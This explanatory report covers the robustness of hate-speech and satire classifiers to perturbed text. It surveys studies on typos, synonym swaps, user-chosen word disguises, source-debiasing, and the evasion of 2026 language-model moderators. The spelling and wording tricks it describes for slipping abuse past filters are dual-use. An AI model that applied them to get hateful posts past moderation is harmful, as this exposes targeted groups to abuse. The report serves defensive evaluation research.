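# How hate-speech and satire classifiers withstand altered text, and what their mistakes cost

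## What the classifiers decide and how altered text defeats them

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one of a fixed set of labels, such as "hateful" or "not hateful", or "satire" or "news". Social media companies use classifiers because people post far more than moderators can read. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) describe classifiers used either as a first filter before human judgement or as a system that acts alone. In both cases, someone whose post the classifier blocks has a reason to reword it and try again, and a very small rewording is often enough to get it through. A perturbation is a change to a text meant to alter the classifier's output while preserving the meaning for readers.

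### From words to a verdict

A classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative should label this sentence from a film review negative: "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd."

The program first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually get a token of their own, and rarer words are split into several (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*). Each token has a number that points to a row in a table of vectors (lists of numbers learned in training). The layers of the network combine these vectors, so that each word's representation depends on the words around it. A final layer produces one value for each label, and a function called softmax turns the values into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose "negative" gets 0.8 and "positive" gets 0.2. The threshold, the score above which a classifier's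 output leads to action, is typically 0.5, so the classifier labels the sentence "negative".

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran an automated attack on this sentence that changed "film" to "films", and the verdict became "positive". The classifier was a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers still adapt to many labelling tasks. Przybyła and colleagues describe a classifier that rated a sentence from a political article as propaganda with 94.76% certainty. After trying 26 reformulations, an attack program replaced the opening word "Despite" with "Given", and the propaganda score fell to 45.35%, just under the usual threshold.

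A newer method uses a large language model, instructed to label text, in place of a specially trained classifier. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) prompted four such models to give a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a reason. On HateCheck, a public set of 3,728 test sentences, all four scored above 0.95 in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful texts caught and the share of acceptable texts let through.

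### Hate speech and satire as labels

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a working definition of hate speech as communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, on the basis of who they are (their religion, ethnicity, gender and so on). It also notes that international law has no universal definition. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy is narrower in one respect, since it covers direct attacks on people but not on concepts or institutions. It could therefore cover ridicule of a religion's believers but would not cover the same ridicule of its doctrine. A classifier learns whichever definition the people who labelled its training data applied.

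So the label depends on the target, and classifiers handle targets unevenly. Wang and Song used 421 HateCheck sentence templates that differ only in which of seven groups they name. Under the benchmark's rules the correct label is the same for every group. Yet naming a different group changed the verdict on 10.5% of the hateful templates for the least consistent model and on 0.9% for the most consistent. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The reasons they gave tended to recast the abuse as personal dislike. When Wang and Song added the benchmark's own definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, the gap stayed. (Swapping the group is a test and not a perturbation, because it changes what the sentence means.)

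Context matters as much, because members of a group may reclaim a word that outsiders use as an insult, and someone answering abuse may have to repeat it. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million texts to five commercial moderation services. The services over-flagged both kinds of speech and missed much implicit hate, which uses stereotype, irony or coded phrasing instead of insulting words.

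Satire uses humour, irony and exaggeration to criticise people or ideas. Classifiers usually label it separately from "real news" and "fake news", and it differs from fake news in intent. According to *SaRoCo* (2021), a study built on a corpus of Romanian news, satirists publish invented stories without meaning to mislead, although the irony can hide that intent so well that readers take fiction for fact. Satire also imitates the form of real reporting. *WISE* (2025) lists absurd scenarios and a sarcastic tone among the cues that identify satire, but these are subtle cues for a program to detect. In principle, two publishers could print the same invented story word for word, one as a joke and one as a hoax, and it would be impossible to tell them apart from the text alone.

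*Identifying Nuances in Fake News vs. Satire* (Levi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2019) describes fake-news sites that carried a small satire badge at the foot of the page to escape demotion. Source labels save work by giving every text from a publisher or account the same label, without anyone reading each text. Facebook's rule at the time allowed this, since a post could count as satire if it came from a known satire publication or if a reasonable person would understand it as humour with a social message. But a classifier trained on source labels may learn to recognise the publisher's habits instead of satire. Some researchers have tried to fix this with source-debiasing, which trains a classifier to ignore who published a text. They call it adversarial training, although it doesn't involve an attack on the classifier.

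### Moderation, credibility and their errors

A moderation task means deciding whether a post breaks a rule and should be removed, hidden or reviewed. A credibility task means deciding how much to believe a text, including whether it is news, falsehood or satire. In both, a false positive is a text that wrongly receives the label that triggers action, and a false negative is a text that should have received that label but did not.

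| Task | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | An acceptable post, perhaps a joke or a reply to abuse, gets flagged as hateful | A hateful post stays up |
| Credibility | Satire or accurate news gets the label "false" | A false story passes as news, or as satire |

Hartmann and colleagues write that false positives in moderation silence people, false negatives leave them unprotected, and both are worse when they fall repeatedly on the same group. Levi and colleagues point out that readers lose entertainment they wanted when satire is classified as fake news, and see misinformation when fake news is classified as satire. Publishers also lose or gain money from these mistakes, because Facebook ranked fake news lower in the feed but did not reduce the reach of posts labeled as satire.

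The same mistake can be a false positive or a false negative, depending on which label counts as positive. A satire detector treats "satire" as positive, so a hoax it labels as satire is a false positive in its test results. A platform trying to limit falsehood would count the same mistake as a false negative. In this report, "positive" always means the label that leads to action.

With a higher threshold, a classifier flags fewer acceptable posts but misses more hateful ones. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

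### Characters, words and sentences

Researchers group perturbations by the unit of text they change. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), character-level perturbations add, delete, swap or replace letters inside a word. Word-level perturbations replace whole words, often with synonyms. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) also counts inserting and removing words at this level. Sentence-level perturbations paraphrase, add or delete sentences, and an attack can combine levels.

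A misspelling can defeat a classifier because it changes how the tokenizer splits the text. In *Noisy Text Data* (2020), BERT's tokenizer splits "natuee", a typo for "nature", into "nat", "ue" and "e". A reader still recognizes the word, but the network receives three fragments unrelated to nature. In *CharBERT* (2020), deleting one random letter from a noun produced completely different pieces about 78% of the time. Whether a typo gets its own token depends on the text used to build the tokenizer's vocabulary. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "teh", which is frequent on the web but rare in edited prose.

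Even random changes to text can greatly weaken a hate-speech classifier. In *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026), randomly deleting 15% of the characters in 3,000 sampled tweets lowered a standard classifier's F1 by 21 points, to 76%. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of targets found. Some of those tweets would probably be hard for a human to read too. *TokSuite* suggests that using a bigger model would not solve the problem. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, and found that tokenizer design mattered more for robustness than model size. A tokenizer that works on single bytes was much more robust than the standard ones that use word pieces.

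Classifiers rely heavily on a few informative words, so where an edit falls matters more than its size. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), a sentiment classifier scored 92.9% on clean sentences. One typo in the most informative word of each sentence lowered that to 69.0%, while one in the least informative word lowered it only to 91.7%. Among hate-speech classifiers, Hartmann and colleagues found that the commercial services frequently relied on the names of groups. A synonym can replace the word that most affected the score without changing the sentence's meaning. It also gets past spelling correction, a common defence against character-level changes, because nothing is misspelled.

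**Sentences.** A paraphrase can express a familiar idea in a form that is absent from the training data. Those data are often less varied than they appear. In one hate-speech dataset that Hartmann and colleagues discuss, 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones came from a single author, so a classifier trained on it may have learned one person's way of being abusive. Adding harmless text can also change the result without altering the offending sentence, because the classifier scores the whole post.

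Classifiers are weak at all three levels because of gaps in their training data. Adversarial training tries to fill these gaps by training a classifier on perturbed examples, but Alsmadi and colleagues caution that this tends to protect only against the kind of attack that produced the examples.

An attacker must also find the right change. An attacker with full access to the model's internals (a white-box attack) can calculate which words to alter. Without that access, the attacker has to experiment. A query is one submission of a text to the classifier by someone testing or attacking it. Many published attacks assume that each query returns a score, so the attacker can see whether a change helped. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's verdict, which is closer to the position of a user whose post has been removed. In one comparison by Morris and colleagues,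 a simple search needed about 27 queries per text and had a success rate of 10.6%, while a more elaborate one needed about 4,400 and had a success rate of 12.0%. A platform that limits repeated submissions would stop the elaborate search long before the simple one.

### When an altered text counts as a successful attack

Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for the original text, *y* for its true label and *x′* for the altered text. Then *x′* is an adversarial example if

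- *f*(*x*) = *y*: the classifier was right about the original;
- *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*: it is wrong about the altered text;
- the true label of *x′* is still *y*.

A computer can check the first two conditions. The third needs human judgement, and most of the arguments in this field are about it. If a rewrite turns a hateful post into a mild one, the classifier is correct to let it through.

For the third condition, Morris and colleagues give four constraints that an altered text may have to meet, and illustrate them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

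- *Semantics*: the meaning must survive. "A winter's day" breaks this constraint.
- *Grammaticality*: the change must not introduce errors, as "Shall I compares thee" does.
- *Overlap*: the two texts must stay close as strings of characters. A common measure is edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. From "film" to "films" it is 1.
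- *Non-suspicion*: the text must not look tampered with. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the sense, but nobody would take it for Shakespeare.

Which of these matter depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone posting abuse may not care about spelling or about looking suspicious, so long as the target understands. Someone passing off a false story as news has to care, because clumsy prose makes the story less credible. Morris and colleagues also note that preserving the meaning does not always preserve the label. For example, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the sense but turns modern English into early modern English. A synonym might likewise change the label of a satirical piece if it keeps the content but loses the humour.

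An altered text is valid if human readers judge that it keeps the meaning that earned its original label. For hate speech, annotators in *HateBench* (2025) checked whether an altered text was still hateful and still targeted the same group. Automated attacks often fail such tests. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they agreed that the changes made by two well-known synonym attacks preserved meaning. The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, below the 4 that meant "agree". When the researchers tightened one attack's rules on meaning and grammar until readers agreed on average, its success rate against a BERT classifier of film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Much of the classifier's apparent weakness had come from rewrites that changed the meaning, and published results on hateful tweets and satirical news need the same check.

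### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts whose label the perturbation flips. It usually counts only texts that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 hateful posts and its classifier catches 900. Recall, the share of hateful posts caught, is 90%. An attacker then perturbs those 900 posts and flips the labels of 450, for an attack success rate of 50%. The classifier now catches only 450 of the 1,000 hateful posts, so recall falls to 45%.

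The two percentages measure different things, and the choice of denominator can make one result look like two. Counted over all 1,000 posts, the same attack flipped 45%. A weak classifier can also show a low attack success rate. If it had caught only 100 posts and the attacker flipped 20 of them, the rate would be 20%, but recall would have fallen from an already poor 10% to 8%.

The figures change again if some of the alterations are invalid. Suppose readers judge that 150 of the 450 flipped posts are no longer hateful and that all the other posts still are. Only 300 flips then count, so the attack success rate drops to 33%. The classifier catches 450 of the 850 posts that are still hateful, so its recall is 53% rather than 45%.

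## A user study of how people disguise abusive posts

A person posting abuse usually can't see the classifier score that many attack programs use to choose which words to alter. Aggarwal and Zesch (2022), in *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, argue that such a person guesses which few words will get the post flagged and disguises only those, because the intended audience still has to understand it. They asked people to make these guesses, then measured how much disguising the chosen words worsened the performance of hate-speech classifiers.

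Researchers already knew that crude edits could fool hate-speech classifiers. In 2018, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, in *Evading hate-speech detection*, tested typos and added harmless words on five classifiers and three datasets. One classifier was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text in order. Its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.74 to 0.25 with added words typical of inoffensive posts, and to 0.15 with typos. Classifiers that read whole words were more vulnerable to typos because they often did not recognise a misspelt word, though typos made no real difference to one of the five classifiers. Added words also lowered the scores of the two classifiers that read characters, from 0.76 to about 0.5. Adversarial training reduced the damage in 12 of 15 tests and made the score worse in the other three. It brought the LSTM back to 0.69 on misspelt posts. The researchers had chosen the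 edits themselves, so the results could not show what an ordinary user would do.

### Three people and 100 tweets

Aggarwal and Zesch recruited three university graduates who were active on social media and gave them a random sample of 100 hateful tweets. They asked the participants to imagine wanting to spread hate past a platform's filter, and to rank the three words in each tweet that they would be most likely to disguise. The example in the instructions was "Researchers should be banished from holy places", with "banished" ranked first, "Researchers" second and "holy" third. The participants' agreement was 0.64 on the gamma measure, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers considered this high.

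The participants only chose words, and a program made the changes later. The researchers ranked the chosen words by giving each one 0.5 points every time someone made it their first choice, 0.33 for a second choice and 0.17 for a third, so a word with two first choices and one third choice would score 1.17. In each test post, the program altered only the highest-scoring word from this list. The study therefore tests people's general sense of which words are risky, not how well they would disguise a particular post.

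For comparison, the program also chose words in these ways:

- every word of more than three letters;
- one word at random;
- one noun, verb, adjective or adverb at random;
- the first word that appears in a ready-made dictionary of hateful terms;
- one word from a "white-box" list. To make this list, the researchers trained an LSTM on hate-speech data and calculated how far each word pushed it towards the verdict "hateful".

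The researchers used four public datasets and kept a tenth of each for testing. The largest has 27,663 posts from the social network Gab, 12% of them hateful. Another has 24,783 tweets that its makers found by searching for words from a hate-speech lexicon, and 6% of these tweets are hateful. A second Twitter dataset has 10,588 tweets, 26% of them racist or sexist, and contains relatively few swear words. The smallest has 7,004 posts from Twitter and Facebook, 36% of them hateful. The 100 tweets in the user study came from the lexicon-based dataset, and the researchers tested the participants' list only on that dataset.

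The table shows the percentage drop from the original F1 score on hateful posts, averaged over all classifiers and types of edit. A 13% drop would lower a score of 0.80 to about 0.70.

| Words altered | Lexicon-based tweets | Racist and sexist tweets | Twitter and Facebook | Gab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every longer word | 16% | 35% | 26% | 28% |
| One, from the participants' list | 13% | – | – | – |
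| One, from the white-box list | 13% | 13% | 16% | 10% |
| One, from a ready-made dictionary | 11% | 1% | 6% | 11% |
| One random noun, verb, adjective or adverb | 5% | 6% | 2% | 8% |
| One random word of any kind | 3% | 5% | 2% | 7% |

### Why one well-chosen word is enough

Altering every word produces the biggest falls in performance, but Aggarwal and Zesch do not count them as real vulnerability. A post disguised that heavily is probably unreadable for people too, so it no longer delivers its message, and most of these perturbations would fail a test of validity. The method overstates the danger more on some datasets than on others. On Gab, altering every word did nearly three times as much damage as altering one word from the white-box list. On the lexicon-based tweets, the falls were 16% and 13%, so altering a single word caused most of the damage.

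Choosing which words to alter at random understates the danger because, as with the typos in *Adv-BERT*, an edit does little unless it changes an informative word. A ready-made dictionary finds better targets, but only if the post contains a word from it. Few of the racist and sexist tweets did, so the fall there was just 1%.

The participants' list did as much damage as the white-box list. Aggarwal and Zesch attribute this to people's intuitive sense of which words are problematic. That makes sense, because the classifiers learned from posts that people had labelled as hateful, so they probably rely on the same words that people notice. The two lists still ranked the words differently, with a correlation of 0.42, where 1 would mean the same order. An attacker apparently needs only to find a word that matters a good deal, even if it isn't the most damaging one.

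People who find the right word by intuition don't need to query the classifier, so platforms won't stop them by limiting repeated submissions.

The comparison with a white-box attack is weaker than it sounds because the researchers took the white-box list from one LSTM and used it against every classifier. An attack that examined each classifier's own internals, post by post, would probably do more damage. The lexicon-based tweets also favour human intuition, because a search for hateful terms mostly finds posts with an obvious word to hide. People might find it much harder to guess which words affect the classifier's decision in tweets that express contempt without swearing.

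The samples are also small. About 1,500 of the 24,783 tweets (6%) are hateful, so the test portion has only about 150 hateful tweets, and the participants' list depends on the choices of three people with similar backgrounds. The samples are enough to show a large gap between a chosen word and a random one, but a difference of one or two points between the participants' list and the white-box list would mean very little.

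### Which edits and which classifiers

The program applied 12 kinds of character-level edit. Three put a space or a mark between the letters of a word. These included the most damaging edits, and they lowered classifier performance by 10% to 25%, depending on the edit and the dataset. The two that removed letters lowered it by 9% to 14%, and swapping two letters lowered it by 9% to 13%. Four edits replaced letters with digits, symbols or accented characters. Three of these lowered performance by 6% to 14%, and the fourth, which had substitutes for only some letters, lowered it by 3% to 7%. Phonetic spelling lowered it by 13% to 14%, although the researchers doubt that many people would use it. Changing the capitals lowered it by 4% at most, because the text was usually in lower case by the time a classifier read it.

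These averages cover every method of choosing which words to alter, including the unrealistic one of altering them all, so they overstate the effect of applying each edit to a single word.

Aggarwal and Zesch describe 12 classifiers and give separate results for ten. Five of these are neural networks, and five use older statistical methods (support vector machine, gradient boosting, logistic regression, random forest and AdaBoost). The drops reported below are for the lexicon-based tweets.

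| Classifier | One random word | Participants' list | White-box list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT | 4% | 27% | 29% |
| Support vector machine | 7% | 18% | 21% |
| CNN-LSTM | 4% | 18% | 18% |
| LSTM | 3% | 17% | 18% |
| Two-directional LSTM | 5% | 15% | 17% |
| Gradient boosting | 4% | 13% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 3% | 11% | 10% |
| Random forest | 3% | 9% | 8% |
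| AdaBoost | 2% | 7% | 7% |
| CNN with attention | 3% | 5% | 5% |

DistilBERT performed best on unaltered text, and its performance dropped the most on altered text. The researchers found that the better a classifier did on unaltered text, the more its performance dropped, so a small drop may only mean that the classifier was weak to begin with. Part of the difference may come from how the classifiers handle spelling. The other nine represented words by the fragments of spelling they contain, which tends to keep a misspelt word close to the original, whereas DistilBERT used a kind of tokenizer that a single typo can disrupt.

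A platform can write a simple rule to undo any disguise it already knows about, such as dashes between letters. Aggarwal and Zesch think this is fairly easy but won't help against disguises that nobody has anticipated. They also warn of false positives, since a platform that strips away disguises to ban particular words may also ban innocent text that contains them. Their example is Richard Gaywood, who could not use his surname on one service because of its first three letters. People who live under censorship disguise words for the same reason as people who post abuse, so a better filter would also help a repressive government silence them.

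### Disguises from real posts

The three participants were only pretending to be abusers, whereas people who regularly post abuse learn from having posts removed and pick up spellings from each other. Two other projects from 2022 started from text that people had really written.

Le, Lee and colleagues, in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from 18 million sentences, most of them from online comments and social media. They then checked whether rule-based attacks modelled on real users produce spellings that people actually write. For five common insults, 52% of the spellings produced by one well-known attack appeared on Reddit, compared with 82% of the collected spellings. For a longer list of offensive words, only 7% of the attack's spellings appeared in 34 million news comments, compared with 56% of the collected ones. The collected spellings had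 an advantage in this comparison because some of them came from Reddit and news comments. People repeat letters, add hyphens, or change a word's capitals to highlight an insult inside it, and no fixed set of rules covers all the changes they make.

Le and colleagues used these spellings to attack a BERT classifier, with a success rate of 82% on tweets from the same lexicon-based dataset that Aggarwal and Zesch used. A spelling corrector and two other clean-up steps lowered the rate only to 64%. Success rate is a different measure from a fall in F1, and the attack was also much stronger than one person's guess, because it could alter several words and check the score after each change. Adversarial training on other human-written spellings cut the success rate from 71–82% to 30–41% across three datasets.

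The only evidence on validity comes from crowdworkers who compared pairs of altered texts. They usually said that the human-written spellings preserved the meaning better than the rule-based ones, but these comparisons don't show how many of the altered texts were valid.

Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, replaced whole words instead of altering spellings. They collected 13 million deleted tweets and kept the 8.5 million that existing classifiers had not flagged. They reasoned that users or moderators had probably reported many of these as abusive, so the tweets should contain wording that classifiers miss. They acknowledge that some tweets may have disappeared for other reasons. They used this collection to train a program to replace offensive words. They developed the attack on a different classifier from the one they were targeting,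 so it needed no queries to the target.

The five targets included two BERT classifiers and Perspective, Google's public service for scoring toxic comments. Before the attack, they caught between 54% and 69% of the offensive tweets in one dataset. The attack lowered these rates by 11 to 46 percentage points, depending on the target and the version of the attack. The largest drop was in a BERT classifier, from 69% to 23%. Readers then checked 50 altered tweets from a second dataset. By majority vote, 31 kept their full meaning, 17 kept part of it and two lost it. If a valid rewrite must keep the full meaning, 38% were invalid, so the drops overstate how much recognisable abuse would get through.

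Rusert and colleagues also repeated some of the 2018 edits. Removing the spaces from a tweet and adding one friendly word had little effect on classifiers that first split run-together text back into words. For a classifier without that step, the share of offensive tweets caught fell from 66% to 2%, and adding the step raised it to 33%. By 2022, platforms could therefore partly counter simple edits, but only if they prepared for them.

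### Language models as moderators in 2026

All of these classifiers are now old, and many platforms have started using large language models to moderate posts. These models capture far more of how people write, so one might expect them to recognize a disguised word.

*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, June 2026) reported that thirteen moderation systems caught less than 1% of altered texts that over 86% of readers could recognise as harmful. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) tested thirteen language-model moderators with posts rewritten to keep their harmful meaning. These posts got past the seven leading models 80.3% of the time on average, and the figure for abusive content was 62.5%.

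The general weakness remains, but the old spelling tricks work much less well against stronger models. In tests by Yang and colleagues, older attacks of this kind got past GPT-4o in at most 10% of cases but got past the weakest model 62% of the time. A platform that uses a small, cheap model may still be vulnerable to the disguises people used in 2022.

The 2026 figures also have limits. The readers who recognised harmful text had been told to look for it, so someone scrolling through a feed would probably notice less. Several of the systems in that study, including GPT-4o, predate 2026. Jian and colleagues studied only posts from Chinese platforms, where people can disguise text using features of Chinese that English lacks.

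Their data do come from real evaders, however, starting with 5,002 posts that had escaped moderation until users reported them. The seven leading models missed 38.4% of these before any further rewriting. This probably overstates how often such models miss ordinary abuse, since every post had already evaded a filter. The 80.3% also includes posts that the models missed from the start. Counting only posts that they first caught, as an attack success rate usually does, gives at least 68%. A moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score, because the set contains no harmless posts and so cannot measure false positives.

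## What satire classifiers learn, and how they handle altered tweets

Hateful posts often contain one or two words that identify them as hateful, and people disguise those words. Satire rarely has such words, but labeling articles by source gives a classifier an easier clue than the joke. If every article from The Onion is labeled satire and every article from The New York Times is labeled news, a classifier can score well just by telling the two publishers apart.

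McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*, argued that a classifier that learns publishers' house style would do badly on publishers it had never seen and would mislead researchers who examined it to learn about satire. They had doubts about an earlier dataset, which took satire from 14 websites and regular news from six. *Satirical News Detection and Analysis using Attention Mechanism and Linguistic Features* (2017) explains that the dataset's makers put each satirical site in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so that the task would not turn into recognising websites. But they did not separate the regular news sites in this way, so a classifier could learn to recognise those six and call everything else satire. McHardy and colleagues could not check whether this had happened, because the dataset did not record where each article came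 from, so they built their own.

### Training a classifier to ignore the publisher

The new corpus has 329,862 German articles from 2000 to 2018, with 320,219 from four regular news sites and 9,643 from 11 satirical sites. McHardy and colleagues left the publishers' names in the text to keep the data realistic. "Postillon" was the third most common word in articles from Der Postillon, the largest of the satirical sites.

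Their source-debiasing method works like this:

1. Shared layers of a neural network read the article and turn it into a list of numbers, called features.
2. A satire predictor uses the features to decide whether the article is satire.
3. A publisher predictor uses the same features to guess which of the 15 publishers it came from.
4. Each predictor adjusts its own weights to reduce its own errors, as in ordinary training.
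5. The shared layers adjust their weights to help the satire predictor and to hinder the publisher predictor.

The last step depends on gradients. A gradient measures how much the error would rise if a weight increased slightly, so training normally moves each weight in the opposite direction. Write *g*ₛ for the gradient of the satire error and *g*ₚ for the gradient of the publisher error. Each weight *w* in the shared layers then changes by the rule

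*w* ← *w* − η(*g*ₛ − λ*g*ₚ)

where η is the size of the step and λ sets how strongly the method penalises information about the publisher. The minus sign before λ is the reversal. With λ = 0, the shared layers learn only to detect satire.

Suppose one weight passes on the word "Postillon". Increasing it would help both predictors, but mostly the publisher predictor, so *g*ₛ = −0.1 and *g*ₚ = −0.6. Without debiasing, the weight grows. With λ = 0.2, the bracket is −0.1 + 0.12 = 0.02, so the weight shrinks slightly. A weight that responds to exaggeration might have *g*ₛ = −0.5 and *g*ₚ = −0.1. The bracket is then −0.48, and the weight keeps growing.

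The table gives the test scores as percentages. Precision is the share of articles labelled satire that really are satire.

| Training | Satire precision | Satire recall | Satire F1 | Publisher F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 99.0 | 50.1 | 66.5 | 49.3 |
| Debiasing, λ = 0.2 | 99.4 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 39.5 |
| Debiasing, λ = 0.7 | 85.0 | 42.5 | 56.6 | 0.0 |
| Always guessing the largest class | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.8 |

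With λ = 0.2, satire detection hardly changed, while the score for identifying the publisher fell almost to what always guessing the Süddeutsche Zeitung would achieve, since that paper supplied over half the articles. With λ = 0.7, both scores fell. McHardy and colleagues concluded that some clues serve both tasks, so nobody can separate the tasks completely. This is plausible, since a site's running jokes are part of both its satire and its house style.

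The researchers also looked at which words received the most attention from the network. In one article from Der Postillon, the ordinary classifier focused on "dpo", the site's parody of the German news agency dpa. The debiased classifier ignored "dpo" and focused on "series of murders", which is not an obvious sign of satire either. In another article, the debiased classifier focused on the joke, a proposal to let refugees' families join them only if the mothers-in-law came too.

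I̶t is hard to tell from these scores how much the classifier really learned about satire.

The main reason for debiasing was to improve performance on unfamiliar publishers, but the experiment did not measure this because all 15 publishers appear in both the training and test sets. Der Postillon also supplied 53% of the satire. A classifier that recognised only Der Postillon would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 53%, close to the actual scores with and without debiasing. The publisher score would barely reflect this, because Der Postillon's articles make up only 1.5% of the corpus. Recall figures for each satirical site would show whether the classifier mainly recognised Der Postillon, but McHardy and colleagues do not give them.

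Source-debiasing does not prepare a classifier for altered text, such as misspelt or substituted words, and the experiment included no such text. In their 2021 survey, Alsmadi and colleagues listed this study as the only adversarial work on satire detection and noted that it was not meant to resist an attack.

### Satire from an unfamiliar publisher

Stöckl (2018), in *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning*, had already tested how well a satire classifier works on publishers it had not seen. He collected 63,868 German articles, removed publishers' marks, authors' names and some footers, and trained a support vector machine. On a random test set, it detected 95.2% of the satire and mislabelled 11 of 11,892 regular articles. But the same kind of program also identified the publisher with 98.4% accuracy, so removing those details had not hidden where the articles came from.

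Stöckl then removed one newspaper and one satirical site from the training data and tested the classifier on their articles. Recall fell to 75%, and F1 from 96.9% to 76.3%. His figures imply that the classifier labelled about 7% of the newspaper's articles as satire, compared with 0.1% of regular articles in the random test. The change of publishers may not explain the whole drop, because the remaining regular articles in the training data all came from two news agencies, so the classifier was not trained on any ordinary newspaper writing.

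Other researchers have tried to deal with the problem when building their datasets. *SaRoCo* reports that some satirical sites mostly mock politicians from one party, so a classifier could label an article as satire just because it contains a politician's name. Its researchers tried to stop classifiers from relying on names, and matched the topics and dates of satirical and regular articles. *FreSaDa* (2021) provides French articles for testing a classifier on publishers that were not in its training data.

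### Random changes to 2,500 tweets

Glenski, Ayton and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deception Detection Model Robustness To Linguistic Variation*, directly tested how classifiers handle altered text. They used about 2,500 English tweets from 2016, all with images, in four classes: clickbait, hoax, satire and conspiracy. Each tweet was labelled according to the account that posted it. The researchers acknowledged that one account may post several kinds of content, but argued that the source's intent and tactics define deception.

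Each classifier combined the text of a tweet with its image and with counts of biased or subjective words. The researchers compared three ways of turning words into vectors. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, while ELMo and BERT adjust the vector to the surrounding words.

The researchers then altered the text at random. The character-level perturbation replaced 25% of the characters in each tweet with others that look the same to a reader. The word-level perturbation replaced 25% of the words with their nearest neighbours, the words with the most similar vectors. The researchers chose the changes without querying the classifiers or targeting informative words, so this attack was much weaker than one that searches for the best edit. Each kind of vector has its own nearest neighbours, so the three classifiers also faced different word changes.

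The researchers tested adversarial training with half or all of the training tweets perturbed. They also built ensembles, in which several classifiers vote on the label. The character ensemble had one classifier trained on clean tweets and two trained with character changes, one with half of the tweets perturbed and one with all of them. The word ensemble used the same clean-tweet classifier and two trained with word changes, and the combined ensemble used all five classifiers.

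The table shows how much the error rate on altered tweets differed from the error rate on clean ones.

| Training | Characters: BERT | Characters: ELMo | Characters: GloVe | Words: BERT | Words: ELMo | Words: GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tweets | +14% | +52% | 0% | +5% | +53% | +6% |
| Half perturbed | +32% | +31% | +36% | +16% | +10% | +16% |
| All perturbed | +30% | +30% | +32% | −7% | −3% | −5% |
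| Character ensemble | +11% | +15% | +2% | +13% | +17% | +10% |
| Word ensemble | +28% | +48% | +21% | +8% | +25% | +6% |
| Combined ensemble | +17% | +21% | +22% | +17% | +9% | +15% |

### Why a 0% rise can be bad news

These percentages are relative changes in error rate. If *e* is the error rate on clean tweets and *e′* is the rate on altered ones, the table gives (*e′* − *e*)/*e*. For example, if a classifier mislabels 40% of clean tweets and its error rate rises by 52%, it mislabels about 61% of altered tweets. A classifier that mislabels 70% of both has a rise of 0%, even though it makes more errors than the first on both clean and altered tweets.

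When trained on clean tweets, the ELMo classifier had the largest rises in error, but Glenski and colleagues report that it still outperformed the BERT and GloVe classifiers. A classifier that already makes many errors has little room to get worse. Random guessing among four classes of equal size would be wrong 75% of the time, so a classifier that starts with a 60% error rate would reach that level with a relative rise of only 25%.

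GloVe's 0% probably doesn't show that the classifier is robust to altered text. Replacing a quarter of the characters at random alters about three in four five-letter words, and GloVe has no vectors for most of the altered words. If errors did not rise, the classifier may have been learning little from the words even before the attack. It could still use the image, which the attack did not change.

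The negative figures in the table are also ambiguous. Classifiers trained entirely on word-perturbed tweets made fewer errors on altered tweets than on clean ones, but this may mean that they had become worse at classifying ordinary text. A platform would need both error rates to decide whether such training was worthwhile.

Adversarial training had a clearer benefit in a separate test, where classifiers sorted 54,500 tweets into trustworthy news, propaganda and disinformation. When the classifiers were trained on clean tweets, their error rates rose by 33% to 38% on altered tweets. When half the training tweets were altered, the error rates on clean and altered tweets differed by at most 3%. The satire test had less than a twentieth as many tweets, which may be why its results are much more erratic.

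### Satire against the other classes

Confusing a hoax with a conspiracy theory may matter less than confusing it with a joke, so Glenski and colleagues also scored the classifiers on separating satire from the other three classes combined. F1 was higher than on the four-class task, as expected with fewer labels. The defences also worked better here than for separating trustworthy from deceptive news, and those that used character changes led to the fewest serious mistakes overall. The paper shows these scores only as points on charts, so the exact size of the differences is hard to tell.

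The researchers suggest that satire stands out because, unlike hoaxes and real news, it is not meant to pass as fact. But the tweets were labelled by source, and the paper does not say whether each account's tweets were all kept in the same set, either training or test, so the classifiers may instead have learned to recognise satirical accounts. The test also had no real news, so it can't show how often the classifiers would mistake altered satire for news, or altered news for satire.

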